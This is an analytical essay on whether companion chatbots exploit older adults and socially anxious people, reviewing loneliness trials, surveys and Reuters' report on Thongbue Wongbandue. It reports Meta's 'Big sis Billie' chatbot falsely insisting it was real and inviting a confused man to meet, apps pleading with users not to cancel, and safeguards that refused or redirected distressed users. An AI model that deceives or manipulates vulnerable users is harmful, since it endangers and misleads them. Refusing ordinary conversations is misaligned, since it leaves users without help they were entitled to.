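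About 84% of these participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Some said that during the break they had asked relatives for recipes or tried out ideas on colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT. A chatbot can apparently displace human contact even when people don't use it for companionship. This matters for older adults, who also mostly use chatbots for general tasks, but someone who lives alone may have no colleague to ask instead.

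The result is barely statistically significant, and participants knew whether they had given up AI. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), which could have distorted the comparison, although adjusting for this gave similar results. The trial also excluded anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week. People who depend on a chatbot for comfort may have been the most likely to refuse, and they might have found the two weeks much harder.

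### Growing attachment without lasting benefit

Loneliness scores don't measure everything relevant to exploitation. Users can become more attached to a product that has stopped helping them, and the British trial found signs of this. In the first session, participants rated the friendlier chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People who talked to the friendlier versions still felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this gap grew over the month. They also became more interested in seeking AI companionship.

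In a study by Kirk and colleagues, about 23% of participants came to like their chatbot less while missing it more. The researchers estimated that one extra person would develop this pattern for every 23 who talked to a friendlier chatbot instead of a colder one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also about feelings. These people did not have a clinical addiction, and the category comes from trends in their weekly and daily ratings. But a company that charges by subscription could profit from customers who want to return to something they enjoy less and less.

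Moderately friendly versions produced the most attachment, while the most effusive one put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were friendlier. The typical 2025 model was closer to the version that produced the most attachment than to either extreme. So a developer could end up with the level of warmth that produces the most attachment just by choosing what users like in a first conversation.

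Liu and colleagues' survey of 666 Chinese companion users suggests that benefit and dependence can go together. Users whose chatbots better satisfied their psychological needs also reported more problematic dependence, such as difficulty cutting down and distress when they couldn't get access. Dependence was also linked to seeing the chatbot as human, but part of that link may come from the questionnaire, since both measures included items about feeling understood. The researchers also recruited from online fan communities, and only 51 participants were 46 or older. Still, the satisfaction of a company's most devoted customers isn't enough to show that it doesn't exploit them.

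Proof that a chatbot made people lonelier would not by itself establish exploitation. The company might have had no reason to suspect the harm, although that excuse becomes weaker with each study like Folk and Dunn's. The loneliness trials are most useful for judging whether a service leaves people worse off than they would be without it. Using a chatbot for a few minutes a day over a few weeks probably doesn't leave people worse off on average.

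An average can hide large effects on a few people. De Freitas describes a survey of 1,006 student Replika users in which 30 volunteered that the chatbot had stopped them from thinking about suicide. They may have been wrong about the cause, but it would be reckless to ignore them when deciding whether to restrict such products. Serious harm could be just as rare, and a trial of a few hundred healthy volunteers would probably miss it.

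The researchers paid people to take part, and most of the chatbots they tested had no subscription to sell, so these trials can't show whether designing a companion to increase engagement makes its users lonelier. Companies are better placed to find out. De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness with a three-item questionnaire, which Chai Research could have added to its 30-day engagement test at very little cost.

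## What puts older adults at risk?

Problems such as bereavement, memory loss and reliance on relatives to set up a phone become more common late in life and could make a person easier to exploit through a companion chatbot. But age alone is a poor guide to who needs protection, because a 62-year-old who has had a stroke may have more of these problems than a healthy, socially active 80-year-old.

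### Bereavement and shrinking networks

*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) gives some idea of how much each circumstance matters. The researchers surveyed 427 people aged 60 and over in Guangzhou, China, and scored their loneliness from 3 to 9 and their social networks from 0 to 30. The network score was based on how many relatives and friends each person was in touch with, could confide in and could ask for help.

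After the researchers allowed for health, income, social networks and other circumstances, an extra five years of age made almost no difference to loneliness (0.05 points). People bereaved in the past year scored 0.86 points higher for loneliness than others. Those who lived alone scored 0.26 points higher, but that gap could easily be due to chance. Among people who did not use chatbots for company, those with a social network score five points lower scored 0.82 points higher for loneliness.

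People with weak social networks were also more likely to use chatbots for company. Of the 100 people with the weakest networks, 56% did so, compared with 34% of everyone else. Recently bereaved people were about as likely to do so as others (42% against 39%). A new widow with three close friends may have less use for a chatbot than a married woman who has nobody to confide in. The researchers recruited participants through health centres rather than at random, so these percentages can't show how common such use is among older people generally.

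People who used chatbots for company were less lonely than those who did not, by 1.6 points among people with fairly weak networks and by 0.7 points among those with stronger ones. We would expect this if chatbots most helped the people with the least company. But among users, each extra point on a five-point measure of emotional dependence was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness, and users with weaker networks tended to be more dependent. The people with the most to gain from a chatbot may therefore also be the easiest to exploit. A single survey can't show whether dependence made people lonelier or lonely people became dependent.

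Older adults who live with family may still have no one to confide in. For *When Humans Don't Feel Like an Option*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people aged 50 to 77 who used assistants such as ChatGPT for emotional support. Twelve of them lived with relatives. Some turned to a chatbot at night because their friends were asleep. One woman feared that her son would think she was nagging, and a 75-year-old man said that people his age wanted to save face in front of friends and neighbours.

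Several also valued privacy. One participant said nobody had the chance to see what she was typing, and another said she didn't have to worry that the chatbot would tell anyone her secrets. Their neighbours probably won't find out, but the company may store the conversations and pass them to a new owner if the business is sold, as Character.AI has arranged to do with its adult users' chats. Someone who confides in a chatbot to protect her dignity could be giving a company the information she most wants to keep private.

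### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Cognitive impairment is a more serious risk because it can take away the knowledge that protects other users. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters investigation, describes Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef in New Jersey. He had a stroke in 2017 and never regained the concentration he needed to cook. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion, and he had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. He lived with his wife, Linda, who booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away. He often stayed up late messaging friends in Thailand on Facebook.

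He began talking on Facebook Messenger to "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta itself had created. His first message was just the letter "T", and the whole exchange was only about a thousand words long. His messages were often garbled, and he told the chatbot that he had had a stroke and was confused. It flirted with him and said it had feelings for him. When he suggested that they meet before going any further, it offered to visit him that weekend.

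He suggested visiting her instead and repeatedly asked whether she was real. The chatbot replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then gave him a New York address and a door code.

On March 25, 2025, his family spent the day trying to stop him from going. Linda hid his phone, and his son called the police, who said they could only persuade him to carry a tracking device. That evening he hurried off in the dark to catch a train, fell near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died three days later, aged 76.

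Reuters also obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages that Meta confirmed was authentic. The rules did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users. They allowed romantic role-play with adults and did not require chatbots to give accurate information. After Reuters asked about the document, Meta removed passages allowing romantic role-play with children, calling them erroneous, but left the provisions for adults in place.

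Meta declined to comment on Wongbandue's death or explain why its chatbots could claim to be human. Its response to US senators' criticism, quoted in Semafor's *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots*, also addressed sexual content involving minors. Four months after Wongbandue died, a Reuters reporter found the chatbot Billie still proposing dates, including one at a real bar in Manhattan.

### What one death can establish

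The case shows how little a label can do when the chatbot contradicts it. A notice at the top of the conversation warned that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" remained in small type below her name, which had a blue tick beside it, Meta's sign that a profile is authentic. Wongbandue asked several times whether Billie was real, and the chatbot said she was. His daughter, Julie, thought that he would probably not have gone if it had not claimed to be real. We can't know that, but Meta could easily have made the chatbot answer honestly.

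One case shows that a product can behave this way, and the reporter's later conversations suggest it was not a passing fault, but a single case can't show how often such behaviour leads to injury. The story has appeared in many places, but repetition adds no independent evidence. *Incident 1180* (2025) in the AI Incident Database, for example, rests entirely on the Reuters report. The case also reveals little about age, because Wongbandue's confusion probably mattered far more than his being 76. A 50-year-old with the same injury might have believed Billie too.

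Wongbandue's case is stronger evidence of deception than of exploitation. Horwitz doesn't report that Meta tried to sell him anything, and the company can have earned very little from a thousand words of chat. The argument that Meta exploited him depends on what it gained from engaging characters in general. Current and former employees told Reuters that the company's chatbot rules reflected its emphasis on engagement. Two people said that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. If Meta let its characters claim to be human to keep people talking, and should have realised that confused users would believe them, it would meet Ferguson's "ought to have believed" standard. The reporting makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

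### Inexperience and reliance on helpers

When Julie looked at her father's phone and said that Billie was an AI, Linda answered, "It's a what?" Linda was a retired nurse, and nothing in the report suggests she was impaired, but she had not come across this technology. Many people her age are in the same position, since fewer than a quarter of Americans aged 65 and over use chatbots.

But the least experienced people often do not use companion chatbots at all. In Guangzhou, people who used chatbots for company were more confident with smartphone apps than those who did not (3.1 versus 2.6 on a five-point scale). Experience may not protect people much either, as the young adults with possessive companions showed. A letter released by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) mentions Joe Riley, a 75-year-old who repeatedly delayed recommended cancer treatment after relying on AI tools for medical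 advice. He seems to have put too much trust in a tool he already used. Researchers could test whether inexperience matters by repeating the farewell experiments with new and experienced users of the same age.

Some older adults also rely on other people to choose or run the software. About a quarter of the Guangzhou users had help operating their apps. A helper might spot an unwanted subscription or explain that a character is not a person. Julie recognised that Billie was a chatbot as soon as she saw the messages, but her father was already in hospital. Helpers can also have their own interests, as do care homes and agencies that buy devices for residents. A tired relative, for example, might be glad of anything that keeps someone occupied for an hour.

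### Savings and fraud

People who have saved all their lives have more to lose than most 25-year-olds, and retirees have fewer chances to earn the money back. This makes older adults an attractive market for an unscrupulous company. Many older adults have very little money, though. In the Guangzhou survey, 29% had a monthly income below 3,000 yuan. There is little evidence about how much older adults spend on companion chatbots or whether companies charge them unfairly.

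Much of the concern about older people's savings focuses on fraud, which is a different problem. In July 2026, Senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Kelly wrote to the heads of nine AI companies to ask how the companies protected at-risk users of their chatbots, including older adults, according to *Kelly, Gillibrand Press AI Companies to Strengthen Protections for Seniors*, from Senator Kelly's office. Their letter cited an investigation which found that people could easily manipulate chatbots into writing phishing emails, which trick recipients into handing over money or passwords.

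In that kind of fraud, a criminal uses a chatbot to steal money from a victim who may never have used one, and the company that makes the chatbot gains almost nothing. When a subscriber tries to cancel a companion app and the chatbot responds with pleas to stay, the company gains at its own customer's expense. Banks, police and better safeguards against misuse can reduce fraud, but they would not change how an app responds to a paying customer who wants to leave.

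The two can look alike to a worried family. Linda thought someone was luring her husband to New York to rob him, and romance scams often involve an affectionate stranger who insists she is real. Some cases could involve both. On a platform where users create the characters, a fraudster could build a charming widower who asks for loans, while the platform earns advertising revenue from the conversations. If the platform ignored complaints about the fraudster, it would be profiting from the theft.

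### Do companions help older adults?

Randomised trials have found a small benefit for depression but have not settled whether these technologies reduce loneliness. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) combined eight trials with 611 participants. Depressive symptoms improved by a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the comparison groups. Only three trials, with about 200 people, measured loneliness. Their combined result favoured the technology, but the margin of error ran from an enormous benefit to a large harm. The trials were too few and too inconsistent to show whether the technology affects loneliness.

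The trials are also weak evidence about companion chatbots because most tested robots, and one tested a computer program for training mental skills. Training programs gave more consistent results than products meant to provide company.

Another review, *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults*, seems more encouraging, since six of its nine studies found significant reductions in loneliness, particularly with social robots. But some of the studies only measured people's loneliness before and after, without a control group, and loneliness can fall over a few weeks for other reasons, such as visits from researchers.

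In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, Murayama and Takase (2025) recruited 73 lonely people aged 65 and over who lived alone in or near Tokyo. They randomly gave half of them a small talking robot, BOCCO emo, for four weeks, while the other half got no robot or other service. The 68 people who finished had an average age of 82, and 64 of them were women. On a loneliness scale from 20 to 80, scores fell by 3.7 points in the robot group and 0.6 in the other group. The robot group's well-being also improved more. The trial found no sign that participants saw or called friends and family less, though it was too small to rule out a moderate change.

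However, trained operators working in shifts around the clock read each participant's messages and wrote the robot's spoken replies. Participants could also exchange messages with relatives through the robot. The trial therefore tested a new way for participants to contact other people at least as much as it tested a machine. Murayama and Takase think the results probably apply to other social robots, but some participants said the conversations felt authentic because a person was writing the replies.

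The benefit was also smaller than expected. Murayama and Takase planned the trial with 7 points as a meaningful difference, but they found a difference of 3.1. Staff from SECOM, one of the companies providing the service, installed the robots and handed out the questionnaires. Participants filled these in themselves, but they knew which group they were in, and some may have been reluctant to disappoint the staff who had brought them a robot.

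*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes several more studies of older adults, but their comparisons vary so much that the results are hard to combine.

| Technology | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI care robot | 60 living alone, for two months | 30 of the 60 had no robot | Loneliness, isolation and depression improved |
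| Voice assistant with enhanced routines | 50 living alone with chronic pain, for 12 weeks | Another set of voice-assistant routines | Loneliness fell in the enhanced group |
| AI smart speaker | 291 living alone, for two months | People who used it less often | Loneliness improved among frequent users |
| Dementia-prevention chatbot | 110 living alone, for eight weeks | Users who felt less "social presence" from it | No significant link with isolation |
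| LOVOT, a companion robot | 15 single people | None | Loneliness improved |

The care-robot study is the best evidence of a benefit. The smart-speaker result may only mean that people whose lives were improving used the speaker more. Both groups in the voice-assistant study had an assistant, so the study can't show whether having one is better than having none.

*Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults* reports a small study of people living alone, in which adults aged 75 and over were significantly less lonely after using an Amazon Echo smart speaker. This study has a similar weakness, since it measured change over time without a comparison group that had no Echo.

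In 2023, New York State's Office for the Aging announced a 95% reduction in loneliness among older residents using ElliQ, a tabletop companion the agency gives them. There was no comparison group, and the agency has some reason to want good news about a product it paid for. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the Japanese trial, in which round-the-clock human operators reduced the average score only from 41.2 to 37.4. ElliQ may well help some people, but it would take a trial with a comparison group to show how much. The agency could run one cheaply by randomly choosing who gets a device first when there is a waiting list.

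There is also little evidence that conversational companions, such as Meela, help the care home residents who use them. Zhang and Qin describe a four-week study of an AI voice companion in post-acute and long-term care, which 23 of 28 participants completed. Depression and anxiety fell, especially among those who had felt worst at the start, but the study did not establish an effect on loneliness. People who score unusually badly one week often score better later without any treatment, so the larger improvement among the most distressed is weaker evidence of a benefit than it seems.

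The people at greatest risk are largely missing from this research. Murayama and Takase excluded anyone with cognitive impairment, so Wongbandue could probably not have taken part. Two of the trials that Gou and colleagues combined used a depression scale designed for people with dementia, but those two trials had only 67 participants in total and tested companion robots. A chatbot that helps a healthy 82-year-old remember her appointments might badly confuse someone who can't remember that it is a chatbot.

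### What older adults say they want

*Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports a June 2020 survey of 825 American adults. Among those aged 65 and over, 76% thought that an artificial companion probably or definitely would not make them feel less lonely, compared with 58% of younger respondents. Almost all the respondents were white, and most were highly educated. Few could have talked to a chatbot as fluent as today's, and a week with a good one might change their minds.

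In this survey, respondents aged 25 to 88 also imagined that they had dementia and that their main carer let them believe an artificial companion was human. Overall, 69% said they would be uncomfortable with this, as did 73% of those aged 65 and over. But 27% of the older group said they would be somewhat or very comfortable with it, so nobody should assume they know what a particular person would want.

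The Singapore study of Ami Chat suggested that chatbots may also put people off by pretending to be human. Yow Wei Quin, who led the study, told Asian Scientist in *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026) that people may want chatbots that interact well but don't "pretend to be people". This goes a little beyond the data, because everyone used the same cartoon character. To test the claim, the team would have to give some people a more human version and others a less human one.

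The same study found that people who rated their health as poorer were more eager to use the chatbot, mainly those who were less satisfied with life or had trouble concentrating. If this also holds for commercial products, their customers will be more vulnerable than the average person of their age, even if companies don't target vulnerable people.

Older adults may also resent safeguards that feel like rejection. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Designing with Tensions*, apparently draw on the same 18 interviews about emotional support. Participants described safety features that refused to continue, redirected them or changed the chatbot's tone while they were upset. Some felt they had lost control of the conversation, and the interruption sometimes added to their distress. A message telling someone to contact a relative may not help if she turned to the chatbot at midnight because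 she didn't want to wake her son. The interviews can't show whether the interruptions also prevented harm, but they are a reason to test safeguards with older users before assuming they work. The objection that it is paternalistic to protect adults from their own choices also applies here.

### Dementia and consent

People can give meaningful consent to using a companion chatbot only if they understand what it is. Dementia can make this difficult long before they lose the ability to understand. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, capacity depends on whether someone can make a particular decision at a particular time, so a diagnosis alone doesn't prove that they lack it. Someone who can remember the relevant facts only briefly may still be able to decide.

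That approach suits a single decision, such as whether to have an eye operation. A companion chatbot is harder because the user keeps talking to it, and may keep paying for it, long after agreeing to use it. A woman who agrees on Monday, understanding that the voice belongs to a computer program, may believe by Thursday that she is confiding in a man, and her agreement does not cover that. Carers would need to check repeatedly whether she still understands that it is a program and still wants to talk to it.

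If she can no longer decide, someone else may have to decide for her. A relative who installs the app doesn't necessarily have the legal power to accept a contract for her or share her private information. Someone she appointed while she still had capacity, or a court-appointed guardian, may have that power, depending on local law and on whether the appointment covers money, care or both. None of this would have helped Wongbandue, who had no diagnosis and whose family did not know he was talking to a chatbot. A safeguard that starts only when someone has a diagnosis or a guardian won't protect people in the months when they are becoming confused.

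Even a relative with legal authority may not choose what the person would have chosen. *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people* surveyed 67 younger adults, and only 30% raised any ethical concern about companion robots. Those who did often excused the problem if a robot soothed their relative or made life easier for the family. Families may well accept deception more readily than the person they care for would, although the percentages aren't directly comparable with Berridge and colleagues' because the two surveys asked different questions.

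One solution is to ask people for their wishes while they can still express them. They could record whether they would accept mistaking a chatbot companion for a human, who may read their conversations and who may end the subscription. This would respect both the 73% who disliked the idea of being deceived and the 27% who did not. But nobody can foresee every change in a product, and people's wishes may change as their memory does.

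Suppose Ruth, the fictional widow whose chatbot plays a man called Sam, writes at 74 that she never wants to mistake him for a person. At 80 she has dementia, lays a place for Sam at dinner and seems happier than she has been in months. When her niece explains that Sam is a computer program, Ruth cries, and an hour later she has forgotten the conversation and lays his place again. Taking Sam away would deprive her of a comfort she plainly values, while leaving him would go against the wish she wrote down at 74. Reasonable people could disagree about which is kinder, but the company should not decide, because it earns another month's fee if Ruth keeps believing in Sam.

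## What puts people with social anxiety at risk?

People with social anxiety may find a chatbot easy to talk to because it can't think badly of them. They can use it to prepare for a difficult conversation with a person, or to avoid it. The second use is more worrying because avoiding people helps keep social anxiety going.

### How avoidance keeps the fear alive

Cognitive behavioural therapists describe social anxiety as a cycle. People with social anxiety expect to behave ineptly in company and lose others' respect. An invitation makes them anxious, so they make an excuse and feel better within minutes. That relief makes them more likely to make an excuse next time. They also never find out whether the evening would have gone as badly as they feared, so the next invitation is just as frightening.

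People with social anxiety can attend a social event and still avoid testing their fears. Garvert, McFadyen and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Efficacy of Modular Digital Psychotherapy for Social Anxiety*, describe "safety behaviours", precautions that keep anxiety going by preventing people from discovering that their beliefs are wrong. A man who says almost nothing at a dinner may conclude that he escaped ridicule only because he kept quiet. Therapists therefore use behavioural experiments, in which people write down what they expect to happen, do the frightening thing without their usual precautions, and compare the result with their prediction.

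Avoiding people normally leads to loneliness, which gives a person some reason to accept the next invitation. Experiments with general users suggest that a chatbot can relieve loneliness for an evening, and that relief makes it easier to keep avoiding people. The chatbot's friendly replies also do little to correct a socially anxious person's fear that people will judge them, because replies from software that can't judge anyone aren't evidence of how people will react.

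Conversations with a chatbot have no social consequences, which makes them useful for practice. Someone with social anxiety can try an awkward opening line 20 times without boring anybody. Li and colleagues report that users practise conversation with companion chatbots, and a commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026) lists this as a benefit for people with social anxiety. But a well-rehearsed script can become a safety behaviour. If a lunch goes well, the person may credit the script, so they eventually need to socialise without one.

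People with social anxiety may still feel judged by a chatbot. *The roles of verbal socialness and visual anthropomorphism* (2025), a City University of Hong Kong thesis on mental health chatbots, found that people who saw more of a mind in the chatbot felt closer to it and also feared its negative evaluation more. A little of that fear might make the chatbot better practice for talking to people, but the closeness might also make it a more tempting substitute for them.

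### Daniel's five weeks

Daniel, the invented 29-year-old who is convinced that his colleagues find him ridiculous, could use the same chatbot in either way.

People with social anxiety may use a chatbot instead of seeing other people. For example, a man might skip Friday drinks with colleagues, talk to the chatbot and go to bed calm. When he turns down a colleague's invitation to a quiz night the next week, the chatbot tells him that it's fine to protect his energy. The invitations then stop, which he takes as proof that his colleagues dislike him. After a few more weeks, he talks to the chatbot most evenings and feels less anxious than he has for months, largely because he has avoided everything that frightens him. He still thinks the colleague who invited him would probably find him tedious.

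Now suppose Daniel uses the chatbot to rehearse. In week one he asks it to play Priya and practises inviting her to lunch. He writes down that he is 80% sure she will make an excuse. When he asks her, she can't do Monday but suggests Wednesday. In week two they have lunch. There are two long silences, and after them Priya talks about her broken boiler. Daniel suspects he only managed because he had prepared questions, so in week three he joins her table without any. In week five he goes to the pub for an hour. One of his jokes falls flat and somebody changes the subject, but Priya still asks whether he is coming next Friday. He is now 40% sure that she finds him tedious, and he uses the chatbot for about ten minutes a week.

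Daniel feels worse on several days in the second version than on any day in the first. If the company asked him to rate his mood after each conversation, or counted how often he came back, the first version would look more successful.

### Do socially anxious people become dependent on chatbots?

In *How social anxiety leads to problematic use of conversational AI* (2023), Hu, Mao and Kim surveyed 516 users, whose average age was 27, and found that more socially anxious people tended to show more problematic use. They proposed that social anxiety leads to loneliness, which leads to rumination (going over bad experiences again and again), which in turn leads to problematic use. The link between anxiety and problematic use was stronger among people who thought the software had a mind.

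*People with social anxiety more likely to become overdependent on conversational artificial intelligence agents* (Hedrih, 2023) describes a study that measured problematic use with a social media addiction questionnaire, reworded to ask about conversational AI. All the participants were Chinese. The study appeared four months after ChatGPT's release, so many participants were probably thinking of simpler products, such as voice assistants.

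*AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link Between Social Anxiety and Psychological Resilience* (Shen, Liu and Yan, 2026) reports a newer survey of 395 adults in China who had used a chatbot in the past six months. Social anxiety was strongly correlated with chatbot dependence (0.62, where 1 would be a perfect match), so differences in social anxiety could account for 39% of the variation in dependence. The link was slightly weaker among people who felt well supported by friends and family.

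Shen and colleagues also asked about resilience, the ability to cope with setbacks. Socially anxious people were much less resilient, but chatbot dependence explained only about 11% of the total link between anxiety and resilience in the researchers' model.

Even that 11% depends on assuming that anxiety comes first, dependence second and low resilience last. The researchers measured all three at once, and their published correlations fit other orders too. For example, people who cope badly with setbacks may become socially anxious and then rely on chatbots. If we assume that order and recalculate from the same correlations, the path through social anxiety makes up about 70% of the link between resilience and dependence. This doesn't prove the second order, but it shows that the data give little reason to choose the first one over it.

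*A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) includes 22 studies with direct evidence on how people use conversational AI. Yan rated 16 of them as weak evidence about cause and effect, six as moderate and none as strong. Most of the studies surveyed people only once, so they can't show whether anxiety leads people to chatbots or heavy chatbot use leaves them out of practice with people. Yan worked alone and didn't keep full records of the search, so the review may have missed studies, but this doesn't affect the objection to one-off surveys.

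The questionnaires also measure different things under similar names. Hu, Mao and Kim's measured signs of addiction. Shen and colleagues' measured how much people relied on chatbots for information, emotional support and everyday decisions, and they warn that a high score doesn't imply harm. A shy person who checks every email with ChatGPT could score high on the second questionnaire and low on the first. Other research concerns attachment anxiety, a fear of rejection or abandonment in close relationships that people can have without being socially anxious. *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* (Petrova, 2025) links this fear to problematic use as well.

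Yan found that most of the research uses student samples, and that Chinese samples are especially common. The results may not apply to a 45-year-old who has avoided meetings for 20 years, or to a socially anxious widow of 75.

### Following students through a term

Surveying the same people repeatedly at least shows which change came first. Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, surveyed 1,200 students at four Chinese colleges three times, about eight weeks apart. Students who felt more supported by AI tools in one survey tended to be more socially anxious in the next, after allowing for their earlier anxiety, loneliness and depression. Students who scored about 13 points higher on the AI support scale, which runs from 20 to 100, scored on average about 2 points higher on an 80-point social anxiety scale.

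That is a small difference, and it doesn't mean that chatbots made the typical student more anxious. Average anxiety fell from 41 to 34 between the first two surveys, though it seems to have fallen a little less among students who felt more supported by AI.

The results for loneliness were more favorable to chatbots. Feeling supported by AI at the second survey predicted slightly less loneliness at the third, although the same link was not clear between the first and second. The benefit was largest among students who already felt well supported by people, while those with little human support showed no clear benefit.

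Hu's study is the best direct evidence that relying on AI comes before greater social anxiety, but it's fairly weak. Hu didn't measure how much time students spent with other people, so the study can't show that chatbots replaced any of that time. Hu also tried a statistical model that separates lasting differences between students from changes within each student, but it didn't produce a stable result. The depression figures are odd too, because the average score was almost the same in the second and third surveys (12.4 and 12.5), yet the share of students above the threshold for moderate depression rose from 55% to 73%.

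### Companionship and treatment

Trials offer better evidence on whether chatbots help, but most tested treatment programs that are very different from companion apps. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety*, came closest to testing ordinary companionship. They asked 176 South Korean students to chat for four weeks with Luda Lee, a popular chatbot with the persona of a 22-year-old student. Average social anxiety fell from 25.3 to 23.2 on a scale that runs to 144. The study had no comparison group, so the students might have improved as much without Luda. They were also less anxious on average than patients with social anxiety disorder.

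Three other papers tested structured treatment, in which a program explains how anxiety works and sets exercises, including facing feared situations. All used the same 68-point questionnaire and a comparison group that waited for treatment.

*Anna vs. Judith* (Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues, 2026) tested two therapist chatbots, one based on cognitive behavioural therapy and the other on psychodynamic therapy, which looks for hidden feelings and repeated patterns in relationships. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) tested an online course in which some participants received written feedback from either a human or a language model about once a week. Garvert and colleagues tested Alena, an app with audio lessons and worksheets but no chatbot.

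| Treatment | People in the trial | Length | Advantage over waiting, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online course, with or without feedback | 263 | 9 weeks | 13.6 |
| Alena, first trial | 102 | 4 weeks | 5.7 |
| Alena, second trial | 248 | 8 weeks | 5.4 |
| Psychodynamic chatbot | 102, shared with the next row | 4 weeks | 5.3 (could be chance) |
| Cognitive behavioural chatbot | 102, shared with the row above | 4 weeks | 2.2 (could be chance) |

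(The Alena figures compare improvement. The others compare final scores, so they include small gaps between the groups that existed before treatment.)

The two therapist chatbots, the only treatments in the table that people could talk to whenever they wanted, have the least convincing results. People using them improved by about 9 points, but people on the waiting list improved by almost 7. A month later, people using the psychodynamic chatbot scored a statistically significant 7.9 points lower than those on the waiting list, though they had started about 2 points lower. More than a third of the people given a chatbot did not complete the questionnaire at that point, and those who did may have been the ones it suited.

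The online course did much better, but the AI probably contributed little to this. People who received feedback finished no less anxious than those who worked through the course alone. AI and human feedback had similar results, with humans ahead by 1.2 points, but the trial was too small to show that AI was as good. A psychologist checked every AI message before it went out and changed none. Only about half of the people given the course completed the final questionnaire, which makes the large overall benefit less certain.

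These results favour structured exercises over conversation, but the trials differed in length and in many other ways. None of them directly compared a treatment program with a companion chatbot.

### Getting better at talking to people

Using a chatbot might make someone more comfortable with chatbots without making them braver with people. The questionnaires in these trials can partly detect this because they ask about fear and avoidance of real situations, such as talking to strangers. But they cover only the past week, so someone who stayed at home might report little fear because nothing frightened them, as Daniel could after his five weeks of avoiding everyone. Questions about avoidance should help identify some of these cases, but counting the conversations people had and the invitations they accepted would identify more.

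Two small projects have tried using chatbots to help people rehearse situations they fear. *VChatter* (2025) describes a system in which one character acts as a therapist and plans the exercises, and two others play people in situations of low, medium and high difficulty. Ten people used it for six days, and the researchers reported that it helped with their anxiety and avoidance. *Explore LLM-enabled Tools to Facilitate Imaginal Exposure Exercises for Social Anxiety* (2026) describes a chatbot that guides people through imagining a feared situation in detail. Nineteen people with symptoms of social anxiety tried it. Both studies were too small to show how well rehearsal works.

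Virtual reality has a longer record in therapy, where people have used it to practice in front of simulated audiences. *Virtual reality in treatment of psychological disorders* reviews six studies on social anxiety. In two of them, practice in virtual reality reduced anxiety about as much as practice in real situations. In a third, virtual conversations and real-life practice both helped, but real-life practice brought broader gains, including a greater reduction in the fear of being judged. Simulated practice can therefore work, but the third study, which is the closest to chatbot rehearsal, suggests that people should move on to real conversations when they can.

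### Who profits when a user recovers?

Alena's course took 10 to 20 minutes a week. A company that sold such a course by monthly subscription would quickly lose the customers it helped. With the earlier figures of a $10 monthly margin and 10% monthly churn, an average customer is worth $100, but someone who recovers in nine weeks and then cancels makes three payments, worth only $30. The company would earn more from a customer who felt a little better every evening but never recovered, and so kept subscribing.

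Recommendations could make up the difference. Suppose each recovered customer brings in *r* new ones, who also recover after three payments and recommend the app at the same rate. The first customer is then worth

30 + 30*r* + 30*r*² + … = 30 / (1 − *r*)

which reaches $100 when *r* is 0.7. Every ten recovered customers would have to bring in seven more. That is a lot to expect from people who may not want anyone to know that they were afraid of parties.

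A simpler solution is to charge once for a whole course, so the company loses nothing when the customer stops. An employer or health service could also pay for results, as the invented health department did for Daniel. A fee for referring people to human therapists would give a company some reason to let users leave, though it might refer people who didn't need therapy.

None of the trials or surveys shows a chatbot company earning more because its socially anxious users recovered. The nearest evidence is that some companies want to demonstrate recovery. The Alena paper lists the company as its authors' affiliation, and *Conducting Behavioural Experiments Using an App-Based Self-Help Program for Social Anxiety Disorder* (Schüller, Kujat and colleagues, 2026) has a co-author from Mindable Health. Good results presumably help to sell an app, especially to a buyer who asks for proof. This weakens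 the idea that companies always gain from keeping people anxious, but it is weak evidence about companion apps, whose customers may never ask whether they are getting better.

Some users would welcome limits on chatbot use. The therapist chatbots in the *Anna vs. Judith* trial accepted up to 75 messages a day, but one participant still found it overwhelming that the app answered no matter how much they wrote, and asked for daily and weekly limits. A subscription company could add such limits cheaply, but more customers might cancel.

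### Advertising to shy and anxious people

None of these studies shows a company identifying socially anxious users and then treating them differently, but companies do advertise to them openly. On Replika's help pages, its maker, Luka, promises users a friendship with "no judgment, drama, or social anxiety". In an older App Store listing, Luka told people going through depression or anxiety that the chatbot "genuinely cares about you".

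Offering anxious people something that might help them isn't exploitation, and therapists advertise to them too. But the claim that software genuinely cares is false, and it is made to people with particular reason to want it to be true. The line about social anxiety is harder to judge. It accurately describes how many people feel when they talk to a chatbot, but it presents the absence of anxiety as a feature of the friendship, even though people usually overcome anxiety by learning to tolerate some of it.

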